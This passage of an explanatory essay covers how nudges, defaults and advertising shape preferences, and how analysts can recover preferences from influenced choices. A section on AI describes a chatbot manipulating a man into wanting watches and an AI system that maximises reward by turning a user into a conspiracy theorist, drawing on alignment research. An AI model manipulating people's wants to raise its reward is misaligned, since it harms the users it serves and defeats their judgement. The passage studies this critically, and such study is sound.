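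A follow-up, *When in Doubt, Follow the Crowd?* (Venema, Kroese and colleagues, 2020), looked at people without a clear preference. It asked 255 people to label colours as blue or green, and showed some of them a bar indicating how earlier participants had supposedly answered. The bar steered answers for seven ambiguous shades of turquoise. A similar bar also steered 97 people who were deciding whether to buy meat products, a choice that many meat eaters feel torn about. So a nudge can work on people who have conflicting preferences as well as on people who are indifferent.

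The same paper describes two examples outside the laboratory. A default that put tax refunds into savings did not work on people who already planned to spend the money. Setting printers to print on both sides cut paper use by 15% in a group where more than half had no clear preference.

A large effect is therefore evidence that many people had weak, conflicting or no preferences. Suppose 40% of employees join a pension plan when they have to sign up and 80% join when they have to opt out. If the default moves only people without a clear preference, at least 40% of employees had no clear preference. The employer can learn something from the 40% who would sign up unprompted and the 20% who opt out, but the other 40% do whatever the form makes easiest.

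This evidence is too limited to support the conclusion that "Nudges cannot get people to do something they do not want." De Ridder and colleagues say that their review is not exhaustive, and they cite a finding that researchers examined why or when the nudge worked in only 24% of 422 nudge interventions. Much of the research on preferences comes from their group at Utrecht University, and most of the choices in it are minor.

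A large effect suggests weak preferences only if people understood the options and could easily choose either one. So the inference also doesn't apply to dark patterns, which worked even on people whom Kugler and colleagues had told to protect their privacy.

### Constructed preferences and stable values

A person can form a preference on the spot and still base it on a lasting value. Hausman gives the example of a long-time vegetarian at a Chinese restaurant. She is unlikely to order a steak, but she may rank the unfamiliar vegetarian dishes for the first time as she reads the menu, and a different font might have changed the ranking. If she orders the aubergine from a menu with a large photograph of it, her order is poor evidence that she prefers aubergine to tofu. It is still consistent with a value she has held for years, and a similar photograph of a steak could not easily have persuaded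 her to order one.

Thoma develops this reply in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2020). She argues that people form preferences between options from more basic desires about the options' features, such as taste, health and cost. If someone makes the same choice in many different contexts, her desires probably determine which option she prefers. If her choice changes with the context, and she hasn't misunderstood the options, her desires probably don't determine a preference. In that case neither choice is a mistake, and there is no fact about which option serves her better. This account avoids the hidden rational chooser, because it doesn't assume that people have a complete ranking of their options.

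In the casino bets, people's desires may not settle how to trade a good chance of winning against a large prize, so their answer depends on whether they are asked to choose a bet or price it. But if the choice were between the safe bet and the same bet with a prize of 11 chips instead of 12, nearly everyone would presumably choose the 12-chip bet and also price it higher. They would still be working out their answer on the spot, but from a stable desire for more money.

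To find stable values in data, a researcher could look for choices that stay the same when the wording, timing and method of asking change. The researcher could also test whether a person's choices among some options predict their choices among new options with similar features. If the vegetarian's values guide her choices, she should avoid meat at other restaurants too, and attempts to persuade her should mainly shift her choice between dishes that fit those values equally well.

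Such tests need many contexts, because people can be consistent by chance. In the model that fitted Converse's data, more than a third of those who gave the same answer three times were guessing. After six rounds, guessers would be about 7% of the consistent group. That calculation assumes guessers are as likely to say yes as no. If every question comes with the same push, and the push makes people without an opinion say yes 90% of the time, 73% of them will say yes three times in a row. So the researcher would also have to vary the direction of the push.

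She would also have to vary which push people get first, since an early choice can create a lasting preference. Suppose she randomly assigns half of a group to be pushed towards the product first and the other half to be pushed away from it first, and later asks everyone the same neutral question. If the two halves still answer differently, the first push is still affecting them, even if each person's answers have become consistent.

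## If persuasion changes what a person wants, which wants count?

A man would pay at most $5 for a desk lamp. After seeing an advertisement he would pay up to $9, so when he finds the lamp on sale for $7, he buys it. He has lost $2 if the lamp is worth the $5 he would have paid before the advertisement, but gained $2 if it is worth the $9 he would pay after. Unlike someone who makes up a preference on the spot, he had a clear preference both before and after the advertisement, but the two lead to opposite conclusions about whether the purchase was good for him.

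The same disagreement arises over every sale that such an advertisement causes. If the lamp had cost less than $5, he would have bought it even without the advertisement, and if it had cost more than $9, he would not have bought it. The advertisement changes his decision only at prices in between, where buying the lamp leaves him worse off judged by his earlier wants and better off judged by his later ones.

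If the advertisement had only given him accurate information about the lamp, his later judgement would be the better one. It is harder to decide which wants count when persuasion changes them without correcting a mistake.

### Does advertising make buyers better off?

According to Bagwell (2007), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, economists have three main views of advertising: it informs people, it persuades them, or it complements the product. In 1978, Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman analyzed advertising that changes people's tastes. They concluded that if a monopolist's advertising raises the price of its product, the monopolist advertises too much, even judged by the tastes people have afterwards. Shapiro (1980), in *Advertising and Welfare*, calls this conclusion surprising.

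Suppose a firm makes lamps for $4 each. Without advertising it sells 100 lamps at $6, and with advertising it sells 110 at $7. Its profit rises from $200 to $330 before the cost of the campaign, so it will spend up to $130 on advertising. The ten extra lamps are worth slightly more than $7 each by buyers' tastes after the advertising, or about $31 more in total than they cost to make. By buyers' tastes before the advertising, the difference might be $19. A campaign that costs $100 therefore does more harm than good by either standard, but the firm will run it. Most of the firm's extra profit comes from charging $1 more for the 100 lamps it would have sold anyway, which only moves money from buyers to the firm.

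The general argument is about small changes in advertising. By buyers' later tastes,

change in total benefit = change in profit − (lamps sold × change in price)

The firm keeps adding advertising until a little more would leave its profit unchanged. If that extra advertising would raise the price, it would therefore reduce the total benefit.

Shapiro objects that this argument fails when there is more than one consumer. Suppose there is only one lamp, and before the campaign Ben would pay $6 for it and Ann $5, so Ben gets it. After the campaign Ben would still pay $6 but Ann would pay $9, so Ann gets it instead. The switch is a gain of $3 by their later tastes but a loss of $1 by their earlier ones. Dixit and Norman miss the gain because they assume that the lamps already go to whoever will want them most after the campaign. So once advertising changes who buys, the verdict can again depend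 on which tastes are used to judge it.

The argument also includes no benefit from making people keener on the 100 lamps they would have bought anyway. If later tastes are the standard, those lamps are worth the same with or without the campaign. Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, instead assume that advertising does not change tastes. They treat it as something people consume, which makes the product worth more to them. *Accounting for Tastes*, Chicago Booth's account of their work, compares this to the way going to the cinema makes people want popcorn. On this view, the man with the lamp has had the same tastes throughout. A lamp alone is worth $5 to him, and a lamp with its advertisement is worth $9.

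Becker and Murphy ask why economists should say that an advertisement changes tastes when they don't say this about a horror film or an opera ticket. Their theory fits a finding that people paid more attention to advertisements for a car after they had bought it. Becker and Murphy judge whether an advertisement is good for people by asking whether people would pay to see it or would have to be paid.

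The next table shows that the same purchase can lead to either answer. The figures give the man's wellbeing in dollars, compared with what it would have been if he had never seen the advertisement or bought the lamp.

| What the advertisement does | After seeing it, without the lamp | After seeing it and paying $7 for the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the lamp more appealing | $0 | +$2 |
| Makes him unhappy not to own the lamp | −$4 | −$2 |

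In both cases owning the lamp is worth $9 more to him than not owning it, so he buys it. But he would pay up to $2 to see the advertisement in the top row and up to $2 to avoid the one in the bottom row. The sales record cannot show which kind he saw.

Becker and Murphy accept that many advertisements are unpleasant. They compare these advertisements to divorce and unemployment, which make people unhappy and also make them drink more. They suggest that television programmes compensate viewers for watching the advertisements. *Becker and Murphy on advertising* (Quiggin, 2006) concludes that, by their own test, most advertising is an economic bad. It also points out that an advertisement can work by making people discontented with what they own.

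Their test shows why an analyst should not treat a higher willingness to pay as a benefit, but someone must still choose between the man's earlier and later wants. He may not foresee how the advertisement will affect him, and he may be glad afterwards that he saw it, so his answer to the question may depend on when he is asked. Becker and Murphy rule this out by assuming stable tastes, but that assumption is not evidence that it doesn't happen.

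### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein face the same problem in *Nudge*, because they aim to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". Sugden (2016) argues in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two meanings of this phrase.

When Thaler and Sunstein refer to what a person wants, they sometimes mean what she would choose if she made no errors, which is the idea behind preference purification. At other times they mean what she already admits to wanting. Thaler once took a bowl of cashew nuts away from his dinner guests, who had been spoiling their appetites, and they thanked him. They plainly wanted him to do it. Bill, however, has eaten a high-fat diet for years and doesn't think he is making a mistake, because he believes he eats sensibly. An expert may say that he would eat differently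 if he were fully informed. Sugden argues that Thaler and Sunstein rely on cases like the dinner guests to avoid seeming paternalistic, but on the hypothetical, error-free chooser to justify nudging people like Bill.

Sugden imagines asking Jane why she chooses cake over fruit when she knows what dieticians advise. She might say that she can't resist it. But she might also say that she loves cake and doesn't want to live to a great age, that she will eat better when she is older, that her fat grandparents lived long lives, or that the experts keep changing their minds. An observer may think these are poor reasons, but Jane would not be admitting an error by giving them. Sugden suspects that such answers would be more common than confessions of weak will, though he has no data on this.

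In his reply, Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, distinguishes three categories of people:

- People who already have a clear preference. Luke wants to take his heart medication but forgets, and he is glad when his doctor sends him text messages.
- People with a self-control problem. Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and he manages it after the government puts graphic images on cigarette packets.
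- People whose preference comes from the nudge or changes because of it. Mary's health insurer enrols her in a cheap plan called Bronze, and she prefers it. If the insurer had enrolled her in the more expensive Gold plan, she would have preferred that.

Sunstein thinks the phrase works well for Luke and Ted. He accepts that it cannot determine which plan the insurer should choose for Mary, and suggests studying people's welfare directly or looking at what informed people choose when they have to choose actively. He also denies that he and Thaler were trying to escape the charge of paternalism. They accept a mild form of it, which he compares to a GPS device that shows drivers how to reach a destination they have chosen.

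The two also disagree about how many people are like Ted. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, and 70% said they did. Sugden (2017), in *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’*, answers that it takes very little to say yes, since the question covers every part of life and problems of any size. The question also began by saying that many people believe they have such an issue, which is itself a nudge. He would prefer to count how many people use tools that restrain them. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, customers used a "panic button" to lock about 3,000 accounts a week. Even if every lock involved a different customer, that would be under 6% of users in a year. However, some gamblers may want to stop but lack the self-control to press the button, so this measure probably misses some people like Ted.

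Mary's case matters more for judging persuasion. If she would approve of either plan once she had it, her approval is equally probable whichever plan suits her better (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it isn't evidence of which one the insurer should have picked. Her disapproval would count against the plan she was in. Sunstein makes a similar point about Gretchen, who likes high-calorie meals but switches happily to salad when her employer rearranges the cafeteria. If she disliked the salad, the nudge would fail the test. Checking for later approval can thus rule out some kinds of persuasion, but when two kinds both leave people content, it can't show which is better. Sunstein recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero comes to love Big Brother.

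Sugden doubts that people's contentment is even stable. In another of Sunstein's examples, Thomas agrees to an operation because his doctor stresses what he could lose without it, but he would have refused if the doctor had stressed what he could lose by having it. Sunstein assumes that Thomas will be happy with his decision either way. But Sugden imagines that shortly before the surgery Thomas reads a medical website that uses the opposite frame, and he may then wish he had refused. Sugden concludes that the doctor changed the context in which Thomas was judging, rather than giving him a lasting new preference. To say which decision makes Thomas better off by his own judgement, one has to decide which context to trust, and his judgement in either context cannot settle that.

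This is a good objection to relying on a single answer that someone gives while the persuader's frame is still in place. It is weaker if Thomas reads both accounts and still approves of the operation, because his approval would then no longer depend on which frame he had seen.

### Liking what one has chosen

Even lasting approval may have come from the choice itself. In 1956, Jack Brehm asked people to rate several items, choose between two they had rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They rated the item they had chosen higher than before and the one they had rejected lower. If the man with the lamp responds the same way, buying it will make him like it more, so his approval will partly be a result of the sale.

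In 2010, Chen and Risen pointed out that the same pattern can appear even if choosing changes nothing. Suppose a woman's ratings vary from day to day, and she happens to give two snacks 5 out of 8, but her average ratings would be 5.5 for one and 4.5 for the other. She will probably choose the snack she really prefers, and her next ratings will probably be closer to those averages. Her choice will seem to have widened the gap between her ratings, even though it only revealed a difference that the first ratings didn't show.

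Voigt, Murawski and Bode (2017), in *Endogenous Formation of Preferences*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. People who had not eaten for at least four hours received 4 Australian dollars and said how much of it they would pay for each of 160 snacks. They then chose between some pairs of snacks, valued every snack again, and chose between other pairs. Random variation should affect both sets of pairs equally, so any extra change in the values of the first set must come from choosing. Half of the snacks were available in an auction after the experiment, under rules that gave people a reason to state their true values.

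When the snacks were actually available, people who chose between two they valued equally were then willing to pay more for the one they chose and less for the other. Voigt and colleagues found no such effect when the snacks were not available. They caution that people's answers were less reliable when nothing depended on them, which could have hidden an effect.

*How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* (Hornsby and Love, 2020) describes other evidence that choosing changes preferences. In one study, people picked between holiday destinations without seeing what they were, then gave higher ratings to the ones they had supposedly picked. Their picks were effectively random, so they could not have revealed an existing preference. A study of 283,000 British shoppers found that people were more likely to repeat a choice the more often they had already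 repeated it. This fits the theory, but it could also happen because shoppers keep buying brands they already like.

Hornsby and Love's own experiment suggests that the effect can extend beyond the thing chosen. People chose between two political candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs. When the candidate they had chosen later revealed a political belief, such as one about abortion, they were more likely to agree with it, whether it was traditionally left-wing or right-wing.

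This makes later approval a test biased towards the persuader, because people tend to approve more of whatever they have ended up choosing. Voigt and colleagues describe it as well established that this effect occurs only when people choose between options they value about equally, so it would not explain why someone came to love a product they had strongly disliked. But people who are close to indifferent are also the easiest to persuade, so the bias is probably most common in the cases where an analyst most needs the test.

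### Identifying with a want and accepting its history

A more demanding test is whether the person endorses the new want. Philosophers disagree about whether endorsing the want as it is now is enough, or whether the person must also accept how it came about.

Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), distinguishes having a want from wanting it to guide one's actions. An unwilling addict craves a drug but wishes the craving did not move him, while a willing addict craves it just as much and is happy for the craving to move him. Only the willing addict identifies with his craving. Frankfurt held that it makes no difference what caused a person to identify with a want. Sunstein uses a similar idea when he describes Ted, the smoker, as having a "second-order" preference to stop.

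John Christman, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), thinks a want's history does matter. On his account, a want is a person's own if she paid attention to the process that formed it and did not resist, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her reflection also has to be minimally rational and free from self-deception and influences that impair it.

Suppose a company's chatbot befriends a man and spends a year making him want to collect expensive watches. It flatters him whenever he mentions watches and gradually convinces him that collecting them is central to who he is. He now wants the watches and is proud of wanting them. On Frankfurt's account, this want is fully his own, and the more skilfully the company persuades him, the more likely the want is to pass Frankfurt's test.

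Christman would ask how the man would have reacted if he had noticed what the chatbot was doing. If he would have resisted, the want is not his own, however much he now enjoys it. But the company could prepare for this too, by having the chatbot persuade him that everyone's tastes come from somebody's marketing, so that he does not object when he learns the truth. Christman can reply that the chatbot impaired the man's ability to reflect. That is probably right, but the man would not say so himself. An observer has to decide which influences impair reflection, and cannot derive the answer from what the man approves of.

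A good teacher also changes what people want. Suppose a girl of ten finds string quartets boring, and her music teacher makes her listen to them anyway. At twenty she loves them and is glad that she does. On Frankfurt's account, her love of quartets is her own, as most people would expect. Christman's original wording makes this harder to conclude, because she resisted at the time. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009) he instead asks whether a person who reflects on how a want developed would feel alienated from it. The young woman would not, so by this test her love of quartets is her own. But her teacher helped form the standards by which she now judges her lessons, just as the company helped form the watch collector's standards.

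One difference is that the teacher also gave her the means to disagree with him. She learned to hear why one quartet is better than another and may now dislike some of his favourites, whereas the collector learned nothing that would help him decide watches are a waste of money. This suggests judging an influence partly by whether it left the person better or worse able to reject the want it produced. This test is incomplete, since a good teacher may instil habits before a child can question them.

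Frankfurt's question is easier to ask in a survey, but a successful persuader can shape the answer. Asking Christman's requires telling people how someone influenced them. Salvi and colleagues came close to this by telling readers which e-books the chatbot had been promoting. The readers who still preferred their book to a dollar had accepted both the book and how they came to pick it, although choosing it may also have made them like it more.

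### Wants that an AI system can change

A machine that tries to satisfy people needs a precise rule for which of their wants to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares several such rules in a mathematical model. In the standard model, an AI system takes an action a in a situation s, which leads to a new situation s′, and a fixed reward function R(s, a, s′) measures how good that step was. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed function with a family of reward functions R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind. The system's actions can change θ as well as the situation. A person in one state of mind can also evaluate steps taken while in another, so the same step can have several values.

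In their main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy videos or do nothing. The videos turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The payoffs for each step are:

| Who evaluates the step | The system shows conspiracy videos | The system does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | −100 | +10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

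One method, which Carroll and colleagues call the real-time reward, is to judge each moment by what Bob wants at that moment and add up the results. The first video scores −100, because Bob still dislikes it, and every later one scores 100. Over H steps, always showing the videos scores −100 + 100(H − 1), while doing nothing scores 10H. With two steps, the videos score 0 and doing nothing scores 20. With three, the videos score 100 and doing nothing scores 30. With ten, the videos score 800 and doing nothing scores 100, although by Bob's original wants those ten steps of videos would score −1,000. A system that maximises the real-time reward will therefore convert Bob whenever there are more than two steps.

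This does not depend on the particular numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases where a person has two possible reward functions and a change from one to the other is permanent. If the average reward per step can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will bring the change about, because changing what the person wants is one way to increase that reward.

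Even if the numbers are right, they show that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist only if the 100 points that the converted Bob gains are worth the same as the 100 that the original Bob loses, and it is unclear how anyone could check this. Letting the original Bob object more strongly when there are more steps to come would not help, because the converted Bob could raise his own figures in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

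The example is also convincing partly because conspiracy theories are usually false. R_θ covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods of learning rewards cannot separate them. Carroll and colleagues mention that a system could evaluate each step by what the person would want if he had correct beliefs. That might protect Bob, but it would not help the watch collector, who need not believe anything false.

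One alternative is to fix Bob's initial wants and ignore any later ones. If Bob is in his natural state when the system learns what he wants, it will never show him the videos. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, it will always show them, and if he later returns to his natural state, it will convert him again, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because the system has kept him in a state where he gives the same answer.

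Following someone's initial wants can change those wants. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. A system that follows his initial wants pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one, although each step he spends as a poet is worth −10 by his new wants.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, and each goes wrong in at least one of their examples.

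| Objective | Wants used to evaluate each step | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's wants at that step | Converts Bob if there are more than two steps |
| Final reward | The person's wants at the end | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The person's wants at the start | Keeps a converted Bob converted, and makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The wants the person would have had at that step without the system | Makes Derek a poet, and gives up on helping people improve their wants |
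| Constrained real-time reward | The person's wants at that step, but the system must not alter how they develop | Often leaves the system doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's wants at that step, ignoring all later steps | Keeps a converted Bob converted, and serves clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set of wants that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose the set, and serving it can still change the person's wants |
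| ParetoUD | Every set of wants the person could come to have | Often leaves the system doing nothing |

Clickbait shows why planning fewer steps ahead is not a general solution. A misleading headline briefly pleases a user, then makes him trust the system less. A system that considers only the next step will show it, while one that looks further ahead can learn to avoid it. Bob's case is the reverse, because converting him is worthwhile for a system only if it looks at least three steps ahead.

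ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, is the most cautious of the eight. It permits only behaviour that is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of wants the person could come to have. Among the permitted options, it picks one that no other can improve on by one set of wants without being worse by another. This protects Bob from the videos and Derek from poetry. But the same rule would forbid an advertisement that made the man want the lamp, because any sale it caused would be a loss by his earlier wants. It could also forbid a good teacher from changing what pupils want, if the pupils would object at the start.

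### Judging the change itself

Another example suggests why none of the eight objectives works in every case. Diana is tired, scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she has more energy and wants it to nudge her even at times when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give this example the same payoffs as Bob's, but many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy videos. Any rule that uses only the payoffs and the way actions change people's wants must treat the two cases alike, so it will get at least one of them wrong by those people's standards.

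The important difference between the cases seems to be how the change happens, which the model mostly leaves out. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that people in their model cannot directly evaluate a change from one set of wants to another. Adding such evaluations would bring the model closer to Christman's account. Diana might accept what the trainer did to her, while Bob in his natural state would reject what the videos would do to him. But once the videos had made him a conspiracy theorist, Bob might be grateful for them, so the designers would still have to decide which of his evaluations to use.

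*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which studies people whose moral judgements change over time, also concludes that the reason for a change matters. If people's later decisions reflect well-formed preferences, an AI system should take them into account. In other cases, it might be better to ignore the change or wait until people have settled on a view. A record of the decisions alone may not show which case applies.

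*Constructive Alignment* rejects ParetoUD as too conservative, because doing nothing always satisfies it. It proposes that a system try to improve people's wellbeing within limits on how it may change them. One limit, which it calls reflective endorsement, is that the person, judging by their final preferences, must not be too dissatisfied with the whole course of events. This limit has the same weakness as the final reward, since a converted Bob would be delighted with what happened to him. Another limit restricts conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. A thorough conversion might reduce that conflict, because Bob would no longer have doubts about the videos.

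*Constructive Alignment* also calls for limits on manipulation, and Bob's protection would depend mostly on these limits. To apply them, designers would need to decide which ways of changing a person's wants count as manipulation, and they could not decide this just by asking whether the person is happy with the result.

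## Can preferences be recovered from choices made under influence?

Economists have studied a simpler problem, in which influence changes what people do but not what they want. They ask how much an analyst can learn about people's preferences when some choices depend on how the options are presented. *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) offers a method that needs no theory of why the presentation sways people and works even if the analyst sees each person choose only once.

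One example is an internet company that wants to use its customers' data to target advertising. Suppose 40% of customers share their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. Customers have the same two options either way, but the opt-in rate would suggest that most of them want privacy, and the opt-out rate that most are willing to share.

### Choosing against the default

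Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

- The default doesn't change what a customer prefers (frame separability).
- Customers who get the opt-in form are similar to those who get the opt-out form, for instance because the company assigns the forms at random (frame exogeneity).
- A customer who would make the same choice on either form prefers what she chooses (the consistency principle).
- If the default affects a customer's choice, it moves her towards the default and not away from it (frame monotonicity).

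A customer who shares her data on the opt-in form has gone against the push, so by the last assumption she would also share on the opt-out form. The 40% who opt in are therefore all the customers who would share on either form. In the same way, the 35% who opt out are all those who would refuse on either form. The other 25% follow the default. If Y(0) is the proportion who share on the opt-in form and Y(1) the proportion who share on the opt-out form, then

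proportion who choose consistently = Y(0) + 1 − Y(1) = 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75

proportion of these who prefer to share = Y(0) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1)) = 0.40 / 0.75 ≈ 0.53

So 53% of the consistent customers prefer to share. The company can be sure that anyone who opts in prefers to share, but not that everyone who doesn't opt out does, because 25 of every 65 customers who don't opt out would have kept their data private if privacy had been the default.

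An analyst who thinks people who follow a default have no real preference can stop there. Otherwise, the remaining 25% of customers matter too, and their choices don't show what they want. The proportion of all customers who want to share is therefore between 40%, if none of that 25% want to, and 65%, if all of them do.

That range depends heavily on nobody reacting against the default. Suppose 5% of customers always share, 60% follow the default and 35% do the opposite. The company would still see 40% share on the opt-in form (5 + 35) and 65% on the opt-out form (5 + 60). But now only the 5% have revealed what they want, so anywhere from 5% to 100% of customers could prefer to share. Most customers could even refuse on both forms when most customers want to share. If 40% always refuse, 30% follow the default and 30% do the opposite, then only 30% share on either form, yet up to 60% might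 want to.

Many companies only ever use an opt-out form. Such a company sees that 65% of its customers share, but not how many would have opted in. Even if nobody reacts against the default, those 65% could all want to share, or they could all prefer not to but leave the form as it is. The company can conclude only that between 0% and 65% of its customers prefer to share, and more data from the same form will not narrow the range.

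### People who follow the default

To estimate a single figure for everyone, an analyst has to assume something about what the people who follow the default want. The simplest assumption is that they want the same things as the people who choose consistently, which would make the figure 53% for all customers. Goldin and Reck expect this assumption to be wrong in many cases, because the same characteristics can affect both what people want and how easily a default sways them.

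If the analyst can observe those characteristics, she can apply the formula to each group separately. Suppose half of the customers are graduates, who care more about privacy and pay more attention to forms:

| Customers | Share when they must opt in | Share when they must opt out | Choose consistently | Consistent customers who prefer to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 30% | 40% | 90% | 33% |
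| Others | 50% | 90% | 60% | 83% |
| All | 40% | 65% | 75% | 53% |

If graduates who follow the default prefer to share at the same rate as other graduates, and likewise for non-graduates, then 58% of all customers prefer to share, the average of 33% and 83%. This is higher than 53% because most people who follow the default are non-graduates, whom the original calculation underrepresents.

Another approach is to make some people less susceptible to the default and see what they choose. Suppose the company simplifies its privacy settings for a random half of its customers, and in that half 45% share when they must opt in and 50% when they must opt out. The proportion who choose consistently, whatever the default, rises from 75% to 95%. The proportion who opt in rises by only five points, so of the 20% of customers who have become consistent, a quarter prefer to share and three quarters prefer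 not to. The range for the proportion of all customers who prefer to share also narrows to between 45% and 50%. Goldin and Reck call a change like this simplification a decision quality instrument. It has to affect how well people choose without affecting what they want, so a simpler form qualifies but a lecture on the dangers of data sharing does not.

### Who wanted the pension?

Goldin and Reck apply their method to a large American health care and insurance firm that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in April 1998. Of the employees hired in the year before the change, 49.1% joined the plan, while 85.9% of those hired in the year after stayed in. The formula implies that 63.2% of employees chose consistently and that 77.7% of these wanted the pension.

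The next table gives the 2018 working paper's estimates for the people who followed the default and for all employees. Every row except the first assumes that nobody reacted against the default.

| What the analyst assumes | Default followers who want the pension | All employees who want it |
|---|---|---|
| Some people may react against the default | 0–100% | 35–100% |
| Nothing about those who follow the default | 0–100% | 49–86% |
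| They want it no more than consistent employees do | 0–78% | 49–78% |
| They want the same as consistent employees | 78% | 78% |
| They want the same as consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| They follow the default because they have little at stake | 56% | 69% |

The last row comes from a model in which departing from the default takes effort, which people make only if they care enough about the outcome. In this model, the people who follow the default are those closest to indifferent, so their preferences should be split more evenly than those of the rest. The estimates for all employees therefore range from 69% to 78%, depending on why people follow defaults, and we can't tell why from the enrolment figures alone.

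In groups where more employees chose consistently, the consistent choosers were also more likely to want the pension. For example, employees who earned more than $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those who earned under $20,000, and consistent choosers in the higher-paid group were about 41 points more likely to want the pension than those in the lower-paid group. If the same pattern holds within groups, employees who followed the default wanted the pension less than other employees did, as in the third row.

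The firm did not assign employees to the two policies at random. According to the online appendix, 58% of those hired after the change earned under $30,000, compared with 48% of those hired before it, and the later group was younger. Goldin and Reck consider the two groups similar enough to compare, and the estimates that match employees by pay and age adjust for these differences.

Some outside evidence also suggests that the estimates reflect real preferences. Employees could keep the employer's contributions only if they stayed for two years, so those who expected to leave sooner had less reason to join. In groups where more members stayed that long, consistent employees were more likely to want the pension, and the relationship was very close (an R² above 0.9). Still, young and low-paid employees might both leave early and overvalue having cash now. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that some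 who consistently turned the pension down would then have been making a mistake.

### Testing the method

A direct test needs a group that chooses without any default. In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) found one in an earlier experiment by Marta Serra-Garcia and Nora Szech, who asked roughly 600 people whether they would get a COVID-19 vaccine. The share who chose to stay unvaccinated was 34.2% when the form was preset to no appointment, 30.3% when it was preset to an appointment, and 33.5% when nothing was preset.

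Goldin and Reck's formula, extended to everyone without adjusting for people's characteristics, predicts 31.5%. Averaging the two default groups, as survey researchers often do, gives 32.3%. The formula also points to the wrong default, because it implies that most people who follow the default want the vaccine, whereas data from the group with no default suggest that about 82% of them don't.

However, the test is weak. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had around 200 people, so each percentage has a margin of error of more than six points. That is larger than the effect of the default and three times the error in the prediction. The 82% is even less certain because it is a ratio of two small differences. Without the extension to people who follow the default, the method produces a range from 30.3% to 34.2%. The experiment gives no reason to doubt that range, since 33.5%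 lies within it.

Benkert and colleagues prefer a method based on how long people take to answer. People tend to decide faster when they care more about the outcome, so a quick refusal suggests a stronger preference than a slow one. If the two defaults distort choices equally in opposite directions, someone who is truly indifferent should take as long to refuse the vaccine when refusal is the default as to accept it when acceptance is the default. The method finds the time at which the proportion who have refused under the refusal default equals the proportion who have not yet accepted under the acceptance default. That proportion is the estimate of how many people truly prefer to refuse. It came to 33.8%, and it was the closest of the three predictions in 57% of simulated repetitions of the experiment. But those simulations treated the 33.5% as exact, so they understate the uncertainty.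 A countdown timer or a page that makes refusal slow would also distort the comparison by changing response times for reasons unrelated to what people want.

Other research examines whether people who follow a default resemble everyone else. *Different defaults affect different groups differently* (de Bresser and Knoef, 2025) reports a Dutch survey experiment in which people could keep their pension contributions as they were, suspend them or double them for several years. Making a three-year suspension the default raised the proportion who chose it by 22 percentage points, and making a three-year doubling the default had a similar effect. The suspension default had the most influence on people with low incomes and high pension entitlements, who have good reason to save less. The doubling default had more influence on patient people, people who don't procrastinate and especially impulsive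 people. These results make it harder to assume that susceptibility to a default is unrelated to preference, although they don't test Goldin and Reck's estimates. An analyst could adjust for income but usually not for impulsiveness, because few companies know which of their customers are impulsive.

The cookie banners that Farronato and colleagues tested are a more extreme example. In ordinary browsing, 66% of users accepted all cookies when "reject all" was hidden, and 18% did when "accept all" was hidden. If every other response counts as not accepting, the formula classifies 52% of users as consistent and finds that 35% of these prefer to accept. Yet 61% accepted on the neutral banner. This figure is within the range of 18% to 66%, but it is far from the 35% we get by assuming that other users have the same preferences as the consistent ones. The reason is probably the same as for the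 last row of the pension table. Only people who care a lot choose consistently, and the researchers estimate that people who reject cookies feel more strongly than people who accept them.

### Using less data or more theory

Goldin and Reck's method is a compromise between two older approaches. In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed inferring preferences only from choices that don't conflict. If a customer shares her data on both forms, an analyst may conclude that she prefers to share. The analyst draws no conclusion if her choice depends on the form. This requires much weaker assumptions about the people whom the form sways. But as Goldin and Reck point out, an analyst usually sees each person choose on only one form and so can't tell whose choices conflict. The approach also leaves out the people swayed by the form, for whom the choice of form matters most.

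The other approach is to model the error. An analyst who knows exactly how a frame turns preferences into choices can work backwards from the choices to the preferences. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) does this with a model in which framing an option, such as by featuring it on a website, adds a boost v to its underlying utility u. If every option has the same u, people choose evenly when nothing is featured, and any pattern in their choices comes from the featuring. If the boost is proportional to u, featuring helps popular products most, and featuring everything at once changes nothing. An analyst who sees choices both with and without the featuring can try to separate u from v. If a shop always features the same product, that product's sales reflect only the sum of u and v.

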